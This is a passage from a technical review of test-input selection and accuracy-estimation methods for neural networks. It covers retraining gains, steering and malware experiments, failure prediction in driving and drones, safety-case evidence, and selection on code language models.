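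As *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out, LURE and uniform sampling are both unbiased, so LURE can gain only by having a lower variance. Its variance depends on the probabilities with which inputs are drawn. Ideally, these would be proportional to the true losses, but the tester doesn't know those. In practice, testers use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the labels. When errors are counted as 0 or 1, they sample in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk. In the earlier example, the risks of 50% and 2% differ by a factor of 25, so the uncertain inputs should be five times as likely to be drawn, and the row of the table with that ratio is the most precise. Testers also mix in a small amount of uniform sampling so that no input has a probability near zero.

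The surrogate can also replace the weights. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) uses it to predict the loss on every input in the pool, then averages the predictions. This can be accurate with very few labels if the surrogate is good, but the surrogate's mistakes directly affect the estimate. If the surrogate makes the same confident errors as the tested model, it will count them as correct predictions.

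Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use predictions without giving up the guarantee. They run a cheap labelling model on the whole pool and record how often it disagrees with the tested network. Suppose the two disagree on 12% of the pool but on only 10% of a random sample, and the network is wrong on 8% of the sample. The sample evidently contains too few difficult inputs, so the estimate goes up by the missing 2 points, to 10%. In general, with $\ell_i$ for the true loss, $\tilde\ell_i$ for the loss according to the cheap labels and $\tilde R$ for its average over the pool, the method replaces each true loss by

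$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

and applies the LURE weights as before. The correction averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate remains unbiased however bad the cheap labels are.

With the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%, about the same reduction as using nearly three times as many labels. The best $\lambda$ is unknown in practice, and a bad choice can increase the variance. If the two kinds of loss vary on a similar scale, $\lambda = 1$ helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, while $\lambda = 0.5$ helps whenever it is above 0.25.

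Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report more accurate estimates and narrower confidence intervals than existing methods on image classification and tabular regression. The gain under distribution shift will depend on whether the cheap labeller still works. If it fails on the same shifted inputs as the tested network, the two will agree on wrong answers, the correlation will drop, and most of the saving in labels will disappear.

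## Which selected inputs improve the model most after retraining?

A team that has labelled 100 test inputs can also use them to retrain the network. An input helps if what the network learns from it carries over to other inputs, which isn't true of every misprediction. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, DSA found the most errors in classification, but retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average. KMNC, the finer version of neuron coverage, found far fewer errors but had the highest average gain, 4.37 points. Both averages depend heavily on how the networks were retrained and how the study measured the gain.

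### With or without the original training data

The simplest procedure is to continue training on the selected inputs alone. This is quick, but the network may forget some of what it learned before. Training on the original data and the selected inputs together protects against forgetting, but the selected inputs may then have little influence. For example, 200 new images added to the 60,000 in MNIST make up only 0.3% of the total.

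Zhang and colleagues tried both procedures on steering images and Android apps. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over four budgets and all the metrics that apply. (For steering, "accuracy" is 1 minus the root-mean-square error.)

| Data | Selected inputs alone | Selected inputs and original data |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, all eight pools | 1.67 | 3.73 |
| Steering, without the adversarial pool | 0.78 | 0.27 |
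| Android apps, all seven pools | 1.09 | 0.14 |

For steering, retraining on the original data plus the selected images raised accuracy by 2.06 points more on average than retraining on the selected images alone. (The study also gives this difference as 3.06, but its detailed results support 2.06.) The whole advantage comes from the adversarial pool, where accuracy rose by 27.9 points with the original data and by 7.9 without it. On the other seven steering pools, using the selected images alone was better on average, although it was better on only three of them. It was also better on the Android apps, in 25 of 28 combinations of pool and budget.

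Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the data. The pixels of a road image form consistent visual patterns, and the old images, they argue, supply a full range of visual contexts, which keeps the updates stable. An Android app is a list of 10,000 binary features, about 99% of them zeros, and a small change can flip its classification. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on new apps alone concentrates learning on the features that distinguish them. But they give much the same reason for the three steering pools where the selected images alone did better, so the explanation could fit either result.

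For digits and film reviews they didn't compare the procedures. They included the original data because Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) had found that this works better, in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*. The gains reported below therefore come from training on all the data for digits, film reviews and steering, but on the selected inputs alone for Android apps.

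### An early advantage for uncertainty

Ma and colleagues found in 2019 that uncertainty metrics select good training data. They trained a network on 10,000 random images, then repeatedly added the 5,000 remaining images that a metric ranked highest, retrained on everything selected so far, and measured accuracy on separate test images. They ran the experiment five times and reported the median. After three rounds on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy had risen by 2.2 points with uncertainty metrics and by 1.5 with random selection or surprise metrics. In the later version of the paper, they report that uncertainty metrics improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random selection.

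This doesn't conflict with the weaker results for uncertainty metrics in 2026, because the two experiments differ so much in scale. Ma and colleagues enlarged their training set by half with the first 5,000 images. At that stage a network still has a lot to learn from ordinary images, and skipping the ones it already handles well saves many labels. Zhang and colleagues added at most 200 inputs, and their networks had already finished training.

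### DAT and MCP

DAT (distribution-aware test selection) first uses a detector to divide the pool into in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. It then selects the in-distribution inputs with the highest DeepGini scores and samples the out-of-distribution inputs at random. This makes sense because the network already handles most in-distribution inputs, so it has more to learn from the uncertain ones, but it needs a representative sample of the out-of-distribution data.

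Hu and colleagues designed DAT after finding that no existing metric was best under all the data distributions they tested. They report that DAT beat the other metrics by a factor of up to five on simulated shifts, and by up to 30.09% in accuracy improvement on natural ones.

In the 2026 comparison, DAT gained 4.01 points on average, less than several metrics not designed for retraining. But it is doubtful that the digit results test DAT as intended. On a pool without shifted images, DAT should choose nearly the same images as DeepGini, but on the original digits with LeNet-5, DeepGini selected 51.25 mispredictions on average, compared with 0.75 for DAT and 1.00 for random selection. The detector may have classed almost every digit as out-of-distribution, which would make DAT select at random.

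*Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining* introduced MCP, which groups inputs by their closest decision boundary, such as the one between 4 and 9, and selects uncertain inputs evenly from all the groups. This avoids a problem with plain uncertainty ranking, which might fill the whole budget with inputs from one pair of easily confused classes. With two classes there is only one boundary, so the balancing has no effect.

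### Small differences between metrics

The next table shows average gains over the 22 classification settings. The values for neuron coverage and LSA are calculated from the study's other results.

| Metric | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| KMNC | 4.37 |
| Geometric diversity | 4.31 |
| Neuron coverage | 4.31 |
| LSA | 4.19 |
| PACE | 4.15 |
| DAT | 4.01 |
| Entropy | 3.69 |
| DeepGini | 3.59 |
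| MCP | 2.85 |
| DSA | -0.28 |

PACE, which selects representatives from clusters of similar inputs, was in the best statistical group in eight settings, compared with two for KMNC and one for geometric diversity. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general use because it is also much faster than KMNC.

Random selection is hard to beat for retraining. Over all 30 settings, including steering, it gained 4.04 points on average, compared with 4.29 for KMNC. One pool, the half-adversarial digits, contributes 1.70 points of KMNC's average gain of 4.37 points in classification, and random selection did better on that pool. The table below shows how much the gains vary between pools.

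| Pool | Random | KMNC | DAT | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half adversarial | 38.34 | 37.42 | 34.48 | 37.01 |
| Digits, half from EMNIST | 5.97 | 5.57 | 5.88 | 5.04 |
| Film reviews, original | -0.95 | -1.34 | -1.34 | -2.85 |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | 6.14 | 6.59 | 6.00 | 3.28 |
| Film reviews, half adversarial | 7.49 | 8.72 | 9.07 | 5.98 |
| Android apps, half from 2018 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 | -23.26 |
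| Android apps, half from another collection | 8.81 | 9.75 | 9.27 | 7.42 |

Gains above 11 points occurred only on adversarial digits and adversarial steering images. In steering, PACE had the best average gain, 5.25 points over eight pools, but the adversarial pool accounts for 5.08 of those points. Training on a few adversarial examples apparently helps a network handle many others made by the same attacks, whichever metric selects them. These pools don't show whether the network would also resist a different attack.

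Some of the measured gain may not come from the selected inputs. On the original film reviews, one recurrent network, a GRU, gained between 2.65 and 4.85 points with every metric, while another, an LSTM, lost between 1.02 and 3.18 with every metric. They started with similar accuracy, 84.68% and 85.47%. Most likely, further training helps the GRU and harms the LSTM, even without new data. Retraining both on the original data alone would show how much of the change the selected reviews cause.

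The two-class tasks show roughly how much the gains from different metrics can differ by chance, because DeepGini and entropy rank inputs identically there and, apart from ties, should lead to the same gain. On the Android pool that includes apps from another collection, both selected 57.25 mispredictions on average, but the gain was 5.71 points with DeepGini and 3.45 with entropy. On a pool of film reviews with 80% negative reviews, the gains were -0.02 and -1.27 points. The two metrics' gains usually differed by less than half a point, but the averages of the top six metrics in the table are all within 0.36 points of one another, which is too close to support a ranking.

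### DSA's losses on Android apps

DSA's negative average is too far below the others to be noise, but it comes from one type of data, Android apps. After retraining on DSA's selections, the model lost 23.26 points on the pool of 2018 apps and 27.90 on the pool of 2019 apps. Without the seven Android settings, DSA's average gain is 3.64 points, compared with 5.17 for KMNC.

On those two pools, the network was retrained only on DSA's 125 selections, of which 120 in one pool and all 125 in the other were apps it had previously misclassified. If most of these were malware it had classified as harmless, it could have learned to classify nearly everything as malware. But this can't be the only cause, because standard-deviation diversity lost about 14 points on both pools with only about four mispredictions among its selections.

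Forgetting doesn't obviously explain the loss of accuracy either. Averaged over all metrics, accuracy on these two pools fell more when the training included the original data (3.6 points, against 2.3 without it). Such a large drop is surprising after training on the old data and at most 200 new apps, so the training settings may be part of the problem.

### Larger budgets

The labelling budget affected the metrics' rankings much more for retraining than for finding errors or estimating accuracy. Standard-deviation diversity rose from last place with 50 labels to first with 200, as its average gain grew from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Geometric diversity also moved up, while DeepGini, entropy, neuron coverage and KMNC moved down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers with a larger budget should select diverse inputs for retraining.

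Their experiment with 500 to 1,000 film reviews only partly supports this. Geometric diversity gained the most, 4.90 points, but random selection gained 4.50. DAT gained 3.90 and DeepGini 3.42. Standard-deviation diversity gained only 1.43, KMNC lost 0.18 and DSA lost 3.43. A team that chose KMNC for its high average at small budgets would have done much better here with random selection.

### Errors that leave the pool

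The study measures the gain on the inputs that remain in the pool, so metrics that find many errors leave less room for improvement. If a pool of $N$ inputs contains $M$ mispredictions and a metric selects $b$ inputs with $m$ mispredictions among them, the largest possible gain is

$$\Delta acc_{max} = \frac{M - m}{N - b}.$$

The effect is small in a pool with thousands of errors, but LeNet-5 misclassifies only 132 of the 10,000 original digits. With 125 labels, the average of the four budgets, DeepGini selects about 51 of those errors, leaving 81 among the other 9,875 images. Retraining can therefore raise accuracy on the remaining images by at most 0.82 points. Random selection removes only about one error, so the maximum gain is 1.33 points.

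The last column of the table is the largest possible gain minus the reported gain, which equals the retrained network's error rate on the remaining images.

| Metric | Errors selected | Largest possible gain | Reported gain | Error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.96 | 0.37% |
| KMNC | 2.25 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.50% |
| MCP | 47.75 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73% |
| DeepGini | 51.25 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37% |
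| DSA | 59.75 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31% |

Random selection has more than twice the gain of DeepGini, but the two retrained networks have the same error rate on their remaining images. DSA has less than half the gain of random selection but a lower error rate. DSA also has a lower gain and a lower error rate than random selection with LeNet-1 and LeNet-4.

The error rates aren't a fair comparison either, because DeepGini and DSA have removed many of the most difficult images, so their networks are tested on easier ones. This makes the remaining error rate favour metrics that find many errors, while the gain is biased against them. Neither measure shows which network would do better on new digits.

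This bias is too small to explain the results on Android apps. Selecting 125 errors from a pool of 16,000 lowers the possible gain by less than one point, but DSA lost more than 20.

A fixed held-out set would remove the bias. Researchers could split the 10,000 digits once, before any selection, into 5,000 for the metrics to select from and 5,000 for evaluation. Every retrained network would then be tested on the same images. The original network would make about 66 errors on those images, so every metric would have the same room for improvement, about 1.3 points. The drawback is that the metrics would have a smaller pool to select from. A difference of 0.1 points would also amount to only five images, so researchers would need to repeat the retraining several times to distinguish a better metric from chance variation.

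## How do the metrics perform in driving, malware detection and other safety-critical uses?

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 test selection methods in 2026. Five of them (DeepGini, entropy, DSA, MCP and DAT) work only for classifiers, so they can't be used on steering networks. Neuron coverage was the best of the other ten at finding steering errors, but on classifiers it found an average of only 8.6 mispredictions, compared with 15.6 for random selection.

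### Steering errors

The study used four networks that predict a steering angle from a road image. Each count in the table is an average over four budgets (125 images on average) and eleven thresholds for how large an error must be to count as wrong.

| Pool | Network | Random | Neuron coverage | KMNC | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dave2V1 | 41.75 | 71.95 | 65.59 | 65.20 |
| Original | Dave2V2 | 38.68 | 56.11 | 38.86 | 71.98 |
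| Original | Dave2V3 | 34.86 | 29.36 | 53.20 | 38.39 |
| Original | Epoch | 27.32 | 57.66 | 36.02 | 17.16 |
| Half corrupted | Epoch | 31.48 | 69.02 | 49.80 | 43.41 |
| Half adversarial | Epoch | 56.43 | 121.98 | 100.48 | 53.91 |
| Label shift | Epoch | 47.61 | 61.50 | 42.77 | 43.77 |
| Half from another driving dataset | Epoch | 28.25 | 61.16 | 31.05 | 28.32 |
| Average | | 38.30 | 66.09 | 52.22 | 45.27 |

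Neuron coverage was in the best statistical group in six of the eight settings, but five of those six use the same network, Epoch. On the original images, it did best with two of the four networks, did worse than LSA with Dave2V2, and found fewer errors than random selection with Dave2V3. The result may not hold for other steering networks.

The thresholds run from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5. At 0 degrees, practically all 125 images count as wrong because almost no prediction matches the recorded angle exactly. This adds about 11.4 to every average in the table. Without the lowest threshold, random selection would average 29.6 mispredictions and neuron coverage 60.2, so neuron coverage's true advantage over random selection is closer to 2 times than to 1.7.

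Averaging over thresholds also makes large errors count for more. An error of 3 degrees exceeds two of the thresholds, and one of 23 degrees exceeds ten. The result roughly measures the average size of the errors, which is more useful for driving than a count of errors.

It isn't clear why neuron coverage works so well with Epoch. My best guess is that it selects sharp turns, where the network may need strong activations to produce a large angle and may also make its largest errors. The label-shift pool fits this explanation. It contains many more sharp turns than the original pool, and random selection finds 74% more errors in it, while the advantage of neuron coverage shrinks from 2.1 times to 1.3 times. An easy test would be to rank images by the size of the predicted angle alone, which would make recording activations unnecessary if it worked equally well.

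### Estimates of steering performance

Random selection estimated steering performance best, with an average error of 1.60 points, followed by DeepEST at 1.95. CES was off by 10.03 points, KMNC by 13.36, and neuron coverage, the worst method, by 20.01. DeepEST was far more accurate for steering than for classifiers, where the study apparently left out its correction for sampling bias. For steering, it used LSA to guide its sampling and found hardly more errors than random selection (38.91 against 38.30), so there was little bias to correct.

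These points are hard to interpret because the study defines steering accuracy as 1 minus the root-mean-square error, which depends on the unit of the angle. An error of 0.05 radians gives an accuracy of 95%, but the same error in degrees is 2.9, which gives a negative accuracy.

The listed accuracies also don't fit the error counts. With Dave2V1, the error on a random image exceeds 3.67 of the eleven thresholds on average (41.75 × 11/125). An error of $e$ degrees exceeds at most $1 + e/2.5$ thresholds, so the average error must be at least about 6.7 degrees, or 0.117 radians. The root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error, so the accuracy can be at most 88.3%, but the study lists 96.35%. The study may have left out the square root, since a mean squared error of 0.0365 in radians corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 10.9 degrees, which fits the counts.

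### Malware that changes over time

The malware experiments are closer to ordinary deployment because the shift arises naturally as developers write new apps. Zhang and colleagues took detectors built on Android apps from 2017 and mixed later apps into the pools. The table shows the mispredictions found for one of these detectors, DeepDrebin.

| Pool | Accuracy | Random | DeepGini | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
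| Original, 2017 | 99.23% | 0.25 | 36.00 | 4.00 | 88.25 |
| Half from 2018 | 96.33% | 2.75 | 55.75 | 3.75 | 120.00 |
| Half from 2019 | 96.36% | 5.25 | 46.50 | 12.25 | 125.00 |
| Label shift | 97.84% | 3.75 | 22.75 | 7.50 | 117.50 |
| Half from another collection | 84.48% | 14.25 | 57.25 | 42.00 | 121.50 |

(The table leaves out the adversarial pool. Its listed accuracy of 57.28% doesn't fit the 11 errors that random selection found there, which imply about 91%.)

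If the detector is as accurate on the 2017 half of the mixed pools as on the original pool, it misclassifies about 6.6% of the 2018 apps and 6.5% of the 2019 apps. Most of the decline therefore happened within the first year.

Uncertainty metrics work well on these pools. At the listed accuracies, labeling 125 randomly chosen inputs should reveal between four and five errors on average, so DeepGini found 10 to 12 times as many. It did worse under label shift, where fewer than a fifth of its selections were errors.

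DSA's counts are much higher still, but as with its film-review results, the study's code may rely on true labels, which a tester doesn't have. Until someone recalculates the counts, DeepGini is the safer choice for malware.

Most malware evaluations test selection month by month, as *DRMD* (2025) describes. Each month, analysts label some of the new apps, and the team retrains the detector on them. The selection scores can also be used for rejection, which means quarantining apps the detector is likely to misclassify and leaving the decision to an analyst.

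In *ADAPT* (2025), labelling the 50 most uncertain apps each month gave better results than labelling 50 random ones when the detector was XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. This supports selecting by uncertainty under real drift, although the experiment measured the updated detector's performance, not the number of errors found.

Two features of malware could still make uncertainty metrics fail. Drift is often abrupt and unpredictable, as *CITADEL* (2025) points out, which limits selection strategies that assume gradual change. A new malware family that resembles harmless apps may also get a confident "harmless" prediction and never reach the top of the ranking.

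The other problem is class imbalance. If 2% of a month's apps are malware, a random sample of 50 contains one malware app on average, and in 36% of months it contains none. Selecting apps by uncertainty could help by concentrating the sample near the decision boundary, but *Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (2025) notes that this approach has been little studied under extreme imbalance.

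### Uncertainty before a simulated crash

Zhang and colleagues didn't test ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout on steering, although both produce an uncertainty score for regression. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether such scores rise before a simulated car leaves the road. The aim there was to predict failures during driving rather than to select tests, but a score that works for this could also identify which parts of a recorded drive are worth labelling.

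The study used recordings of simulated drives containing 265 failures. These happened in extreme weather or darkness, in milder bad weather, or in sunny conditions with networks that had deliberately introduced defects. The study set an alarm threshold from normal sunny driving, then checked whether the highest score in a one-second window exceeded it one, two or three seconds before each failure. For comparison, it included SelfOracle, which measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the driving network's attention.

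Recall is the share of failures that a method predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. Both are averages over the three groups and three warning times, except in the last column.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Precision in extreme conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% | 42% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 42% |
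| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 22% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 72% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 19% |

Ensembles did best overall. According to the paper's abstract, they detected most failures without false alarms, even with relatively few networks. In extreme conditions, however, more than half the alarms from ensembles of five and ten networks were false. Predictions were also worse further ahead of a failure. The largest ensemble's recall fell from 100% at one second to 84% at three seconds, about the time needed to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour.

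In the two weather groups, a method can do well just by detecting the weather, because its threshold comes from sunny driving. That can't explain the results on drives by defective networks, where the ensembles still predicted 92% to 95% of the failures, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. However, the recordings of these drives came from an earlier study, and Grewal and colleagues computed the uncertainty with stable networks they had trained themselves. The scores therefore seem to reflect how unusual the view had become for the stable networks, for example because the car was drifting out of its lane. They don't show that a defective network is uncertain about its own mistakes.

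The precision values would also be much lower on real roads, where failures are much rarer. If one window in 100,000 precedes a failure, a monitor that catches 94% of failures and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 normal windows would raise about 106 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### Unsafe drone flights

A system can behave dangerously without any sign of uncertainty. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated drones that had to fly between obstacles. Three of the researchers labelled each flight by majority vote. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a risky course. They called it uncertain if the drone's path was erratic, so uncertainty here means visible hesitation rather than a score from a neural network.

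| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights that were also uncertain | 16 (64%) | 123 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights | 32 | 166 |
| Uncertain flights that stayed safe | 16 (50%) | 43 (26%) |

Reviewing only the uncertain flights in the first set would mean examining 17% of all flights and finding 64% of the unsafe ones, so uncertainty helps find unsafe flights. But it would miss nine of the 25 unsafe flights, because in those the drone flew steadily into danger.

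These percentages are less precise than 189 independent flights would give, because the flights cover only 21 obstacle courses, each flown nine times. The study calculates its confidence intervals as if every flight were independent.

Khatiri and colleagues also built an automatic detector that looks for unusual changes in the drone's heading. On average, its first warning came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle, which leaves plenty of time to react. But it found only 52% of the unsafe flights in the first, more varied set, compared with 87% in the second. Its precision was 43% and 74%, respectively.

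### Skipping unsurprising road images

Carmakers can also use a metric to decide which images not to label. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this with Hyundai on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Labelling is expensive because people have to colour in each region by hand. The study estimates that labelling one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars, based on a labelling service's public prices.

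For each of the experiment's 2,186 test images, the team averaged the surprise of the pixels in a class and compared it with the intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. More surprising images had lower IoU, with rank correlations between -0.46 and -0.72 for lanes, road markers, road surface and vehicles. MDSA did about as well as LSA and processed more than 200 times as many pixels per second.

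The team then simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and accepting the network's output for them as correct. When they left up to half the images unlabelled, fewer than 5% of those had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers.

That large saving may well be worth the small loss during development, but the remaining errors are a bigger concern for safety. If a company skipped 50,000 of 100,000 images, a 5% rate would leave up to 2,500 images with a badly segmented class unchecked. The least surprising images mostly showed empty road, while the most surprising ones had complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night. This suggests that the skipped errors are often harmless, but the study didn't measure their consequences. Its classes also don't include pedestrians or cyclists, so it didn't test for the errors that could matter most.

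Surprise was less useful for choosing training images. Adding 1,675 highly surprising images raised the IoU for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to 0.433, compared with 0.425 for random images. With 5,025 images, random selection was slightly better (0.442 against 0.439). Each value comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Medical images and severe shifts

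A metric that selects unfamiliar inputs can pick ones the network handles well and miss ones it gets wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks segmented some shifted images well and failed on some images from the training distribution, especially in its Covid and kidney tumour datasets. A hospital that checked only scans from a new machine would miss any failures on scans from the machines it already used.

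Uncertainty also becomes less informative when a network fails badly. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images and measured the Dice score, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance).

| Shift | Dice score | AUROC of uncertainty |
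|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

Uncertainty scores were still somewhat useful even when segmentation had become very inaccurate. But under the strong shift most pixels were wrong, so sending the uncertain ones to a person couldn't fix much. The paper recommends regularly measuring the AUROC on a small labelled sample, since a team can't otherwise tell how far to trust the scores.

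### Why a misprediction count says little about safety

The harm to expect from a system depends on more than how often it is wrong:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x)\, c(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often the system meets situation $x$, $r(x)$ is the chance that the network gets it wrong, and $c(x)$ is the average harm when it does. Metrics that look for errors try to find inputs with a high $r(x)$ and ignore the other two factors. The numbers in this example are invented:

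| Situation | Frames per million | Chance of an error | Errors | Harm per error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn lane marking, empty road | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Partly hidden car ahead | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Pedestrian at night | 10 | 20% | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Worn lane markings cause 99.8% of the errors but only 11% of the expected harm. A metric could use a 200-label budget entirely on these errors and get a perfect misprediction count without selecting any errors involving pedestrians. Malware detection has the same problem, because a missed banking trojan and a false alarm about a harmless game each count as one misprediction.

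The harm each error causes is hard to know because a wrong output often has no effect on the whole system. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules. Small amounts of noise caused only a few failures, moderate amounts caused failures in at most 17% of cases, and only extreme amounts made the system fail consistently.

Small errors can also add up to an accident. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes offline testing, which compares a network's outputs with recorded data, from online testing, in which the network drives a simulated car and its outputs affect its next inputs. Studies of test selection have so far used offline testing. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that offline testing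 missed many of the safety violations that appeared online, although large offline errors always led to severe violations.

A simple calculation shows how offline testing can miss a violation. A car with a distance of $L$ between its axles, driving at speed $v$ with a constant error $\delta$ in the angle of its front wheels, moves sideways by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{(vt)^2 \tan\delta}{2L}$$

in time $t$ if nothing corrects it. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and with $L$ = 2.7 metres, an error of 1 degree moves the car about 5 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Yet none of those frames would count as wrong at a threshold of 2.5 degrees. An error of 10 degrees in a single frame that lasts a twentieth of a second moves the car by 1.5 centimetres and turns it by 2.5 degrees, which the next frames can correct. Offline testing would count that frame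 as a misprediction at four of the eleven thresholds.

Differences in how long errors last may also reconcile the two findings above. Random noise can partly cancel out from one frame to the next, but a network that misjudges a scene badly will probably misjudge the next few frames too, because they look almost the same.

### What a safety argument needs from test data

Developers of safety-critical systems traditionally write a safety case, which Khatiri and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are tolerable. A safety case applies to a specific use in specific conditions. Developers can use a list of mispredictions to improve the system before they make that argument, but the list doesn't show how often the system fails.

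Finding no errors among the inputs an error-seeking metric selects is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If $n$ randomly chosen inputs contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the pool's error rate is about $3/n$, or 1.5% for 200 inputs. If the 200 inputs with the highest DeepGini scores contain no errors, testers cannot infer such a limit without further assumptions, because the network may still make confident errors on the rest.

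Weighted sampling can estimate an error rate, and it can also account for severity. Multiplying each error in the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator by $c_i$, the harm that an error on input $i$ would cause, gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm per input. The estimate is most precise when the probability of drawing an input is proportional to $c_i\sqrt{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the true risk of an error. An input with a 2% risk and a harm of 100 should be 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 50% risk and a harm of 1, whereas DeepGini would normally rank the second input higher. However, the tester has to estimate the possible harm before anyone has labelled the input, for instance from a map that shows a school nearby.

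No sampling method can find a hazard that isn't in the pool. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 frames, a pool of 10,000 independently collected frames has a 37% chance of not containing it. To show with random samples that failures occur in fewer than one in a million frames, testers would have to label about three million frames and find no failures. Frames from the same drive resemble one another, so even a perfect result on a large pool may be weak evidence of performance on other roads. Testers therefore have to create rare hazards in simulation or on a test track, and estimate separately how often they occur in traffic.

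Khatiri and colleagues note that a safety case written at design time may lose its validity when operating conditions change. They describe dynamic safety cases, which use data from the running system to update confidence in each claim. Uncertainty and surprise scores can contribute by signalling that conditions have changed, but the team still has to label a random or properly weighted sample from the new conditions to estimate how much the failure rate has changed.

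## Do the findings carry over to language models?

The largest network Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 is a steering model with about 19 million parameters, and their four film-review classifiers have fewer than 700,000 each. Current language models have billions, and people mostly use them to generate text rather than classify it. Other studies have tested selection on language models, and their results are much clearer for classification than for text generation.

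### Seventeen models that classify code

Asgari and colleagues repeated earlier selection experiments, this time on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 370 times as many as the steering network. They used 17 published models, each of which other developers had fine-tuned for one of three tasks.

| Task | Models | Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection: do two pieces of Java code do the same thing? | 3 | 415,416 | 65.7% to 99.0% |
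| Vulnerability detection: does a piece of C code have a security flaw? | 5 | 2,732 | 46.0% to 68.7% |
| Technical debt: do the developers admit to maintenance problems in the code? | 9 | 1,255 | 41.9% to 74.8% |

Most of these models are weak. Two of them answer a yes-or-no question correctly less than half the time. A random sample of test inputs therefore already contains many that the model gets wrong, so a selection metric has less room to improve on random selection than it does on MNIST.

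The study combined seven scores (maximum probability, margin, entropy, DeepGini, LSA, DSA and MDSA) with twelve sampling strategies and used random selection as the baseline. It ran every combination 30 times with budgets from 50 to 800 labels and reports the 200-label results in detail. All twelve strategies sample at random, either favouring inputs with high scores or drawing from groups of inputs with similar scores, and then adjust their accuracy estimates to account for this. None just labels the 200 highest-scoring inputs, so the study doesn't directly test the rankings that the image studies compared.

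### Errors found in the code models

DeepEST had the best overall rank for finding errors. The table shows how many errors it found with each score among 200 labeled examples, averaged over the models for each task.

| Score | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 40.6 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Maximum probability | 76.3 | 94.8 | 101.8 |
| Margin | 76.6 | 94.5 | 101.9 |
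| DeepGini | 71.3 | 95.2 | 102.5 |
| Entropy | 69.2 | 94.6 | 83.7 |
| LSA | 63.0 | 76.9 | 105.6 |
| DSA | 88.4 | 74.9 | 119.3 |
| MDSA | 72.7 | 70.6 | 108.4 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the better guide to errors. Margin and maximum probability have the best average ranks over all tasks, strategies and budgets. Their advantage in the table is that they are more reliable than DSA, which found the most errors on two of the three tasks but fewer than random selection on the third.

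DSA's results also varied greatly between models. With a strategy called RHC sampling, DSA found 97 errors per 200 labels in clone detection and margin found 92, but the interquartile range over the three models was 78 for DSA and 8 for margin. For three values, the usual formula makes this range half the distance between the highest and the lowest, and the figures for random selection fit that formula. DSA's best and worst results must therefore have been about 157 errors apart, with more than 150 errors found on one clone detector and fewer than 50 on another. Margin found at least 80 on all three, including the detector that is 99% accurate, where random selection would find two.

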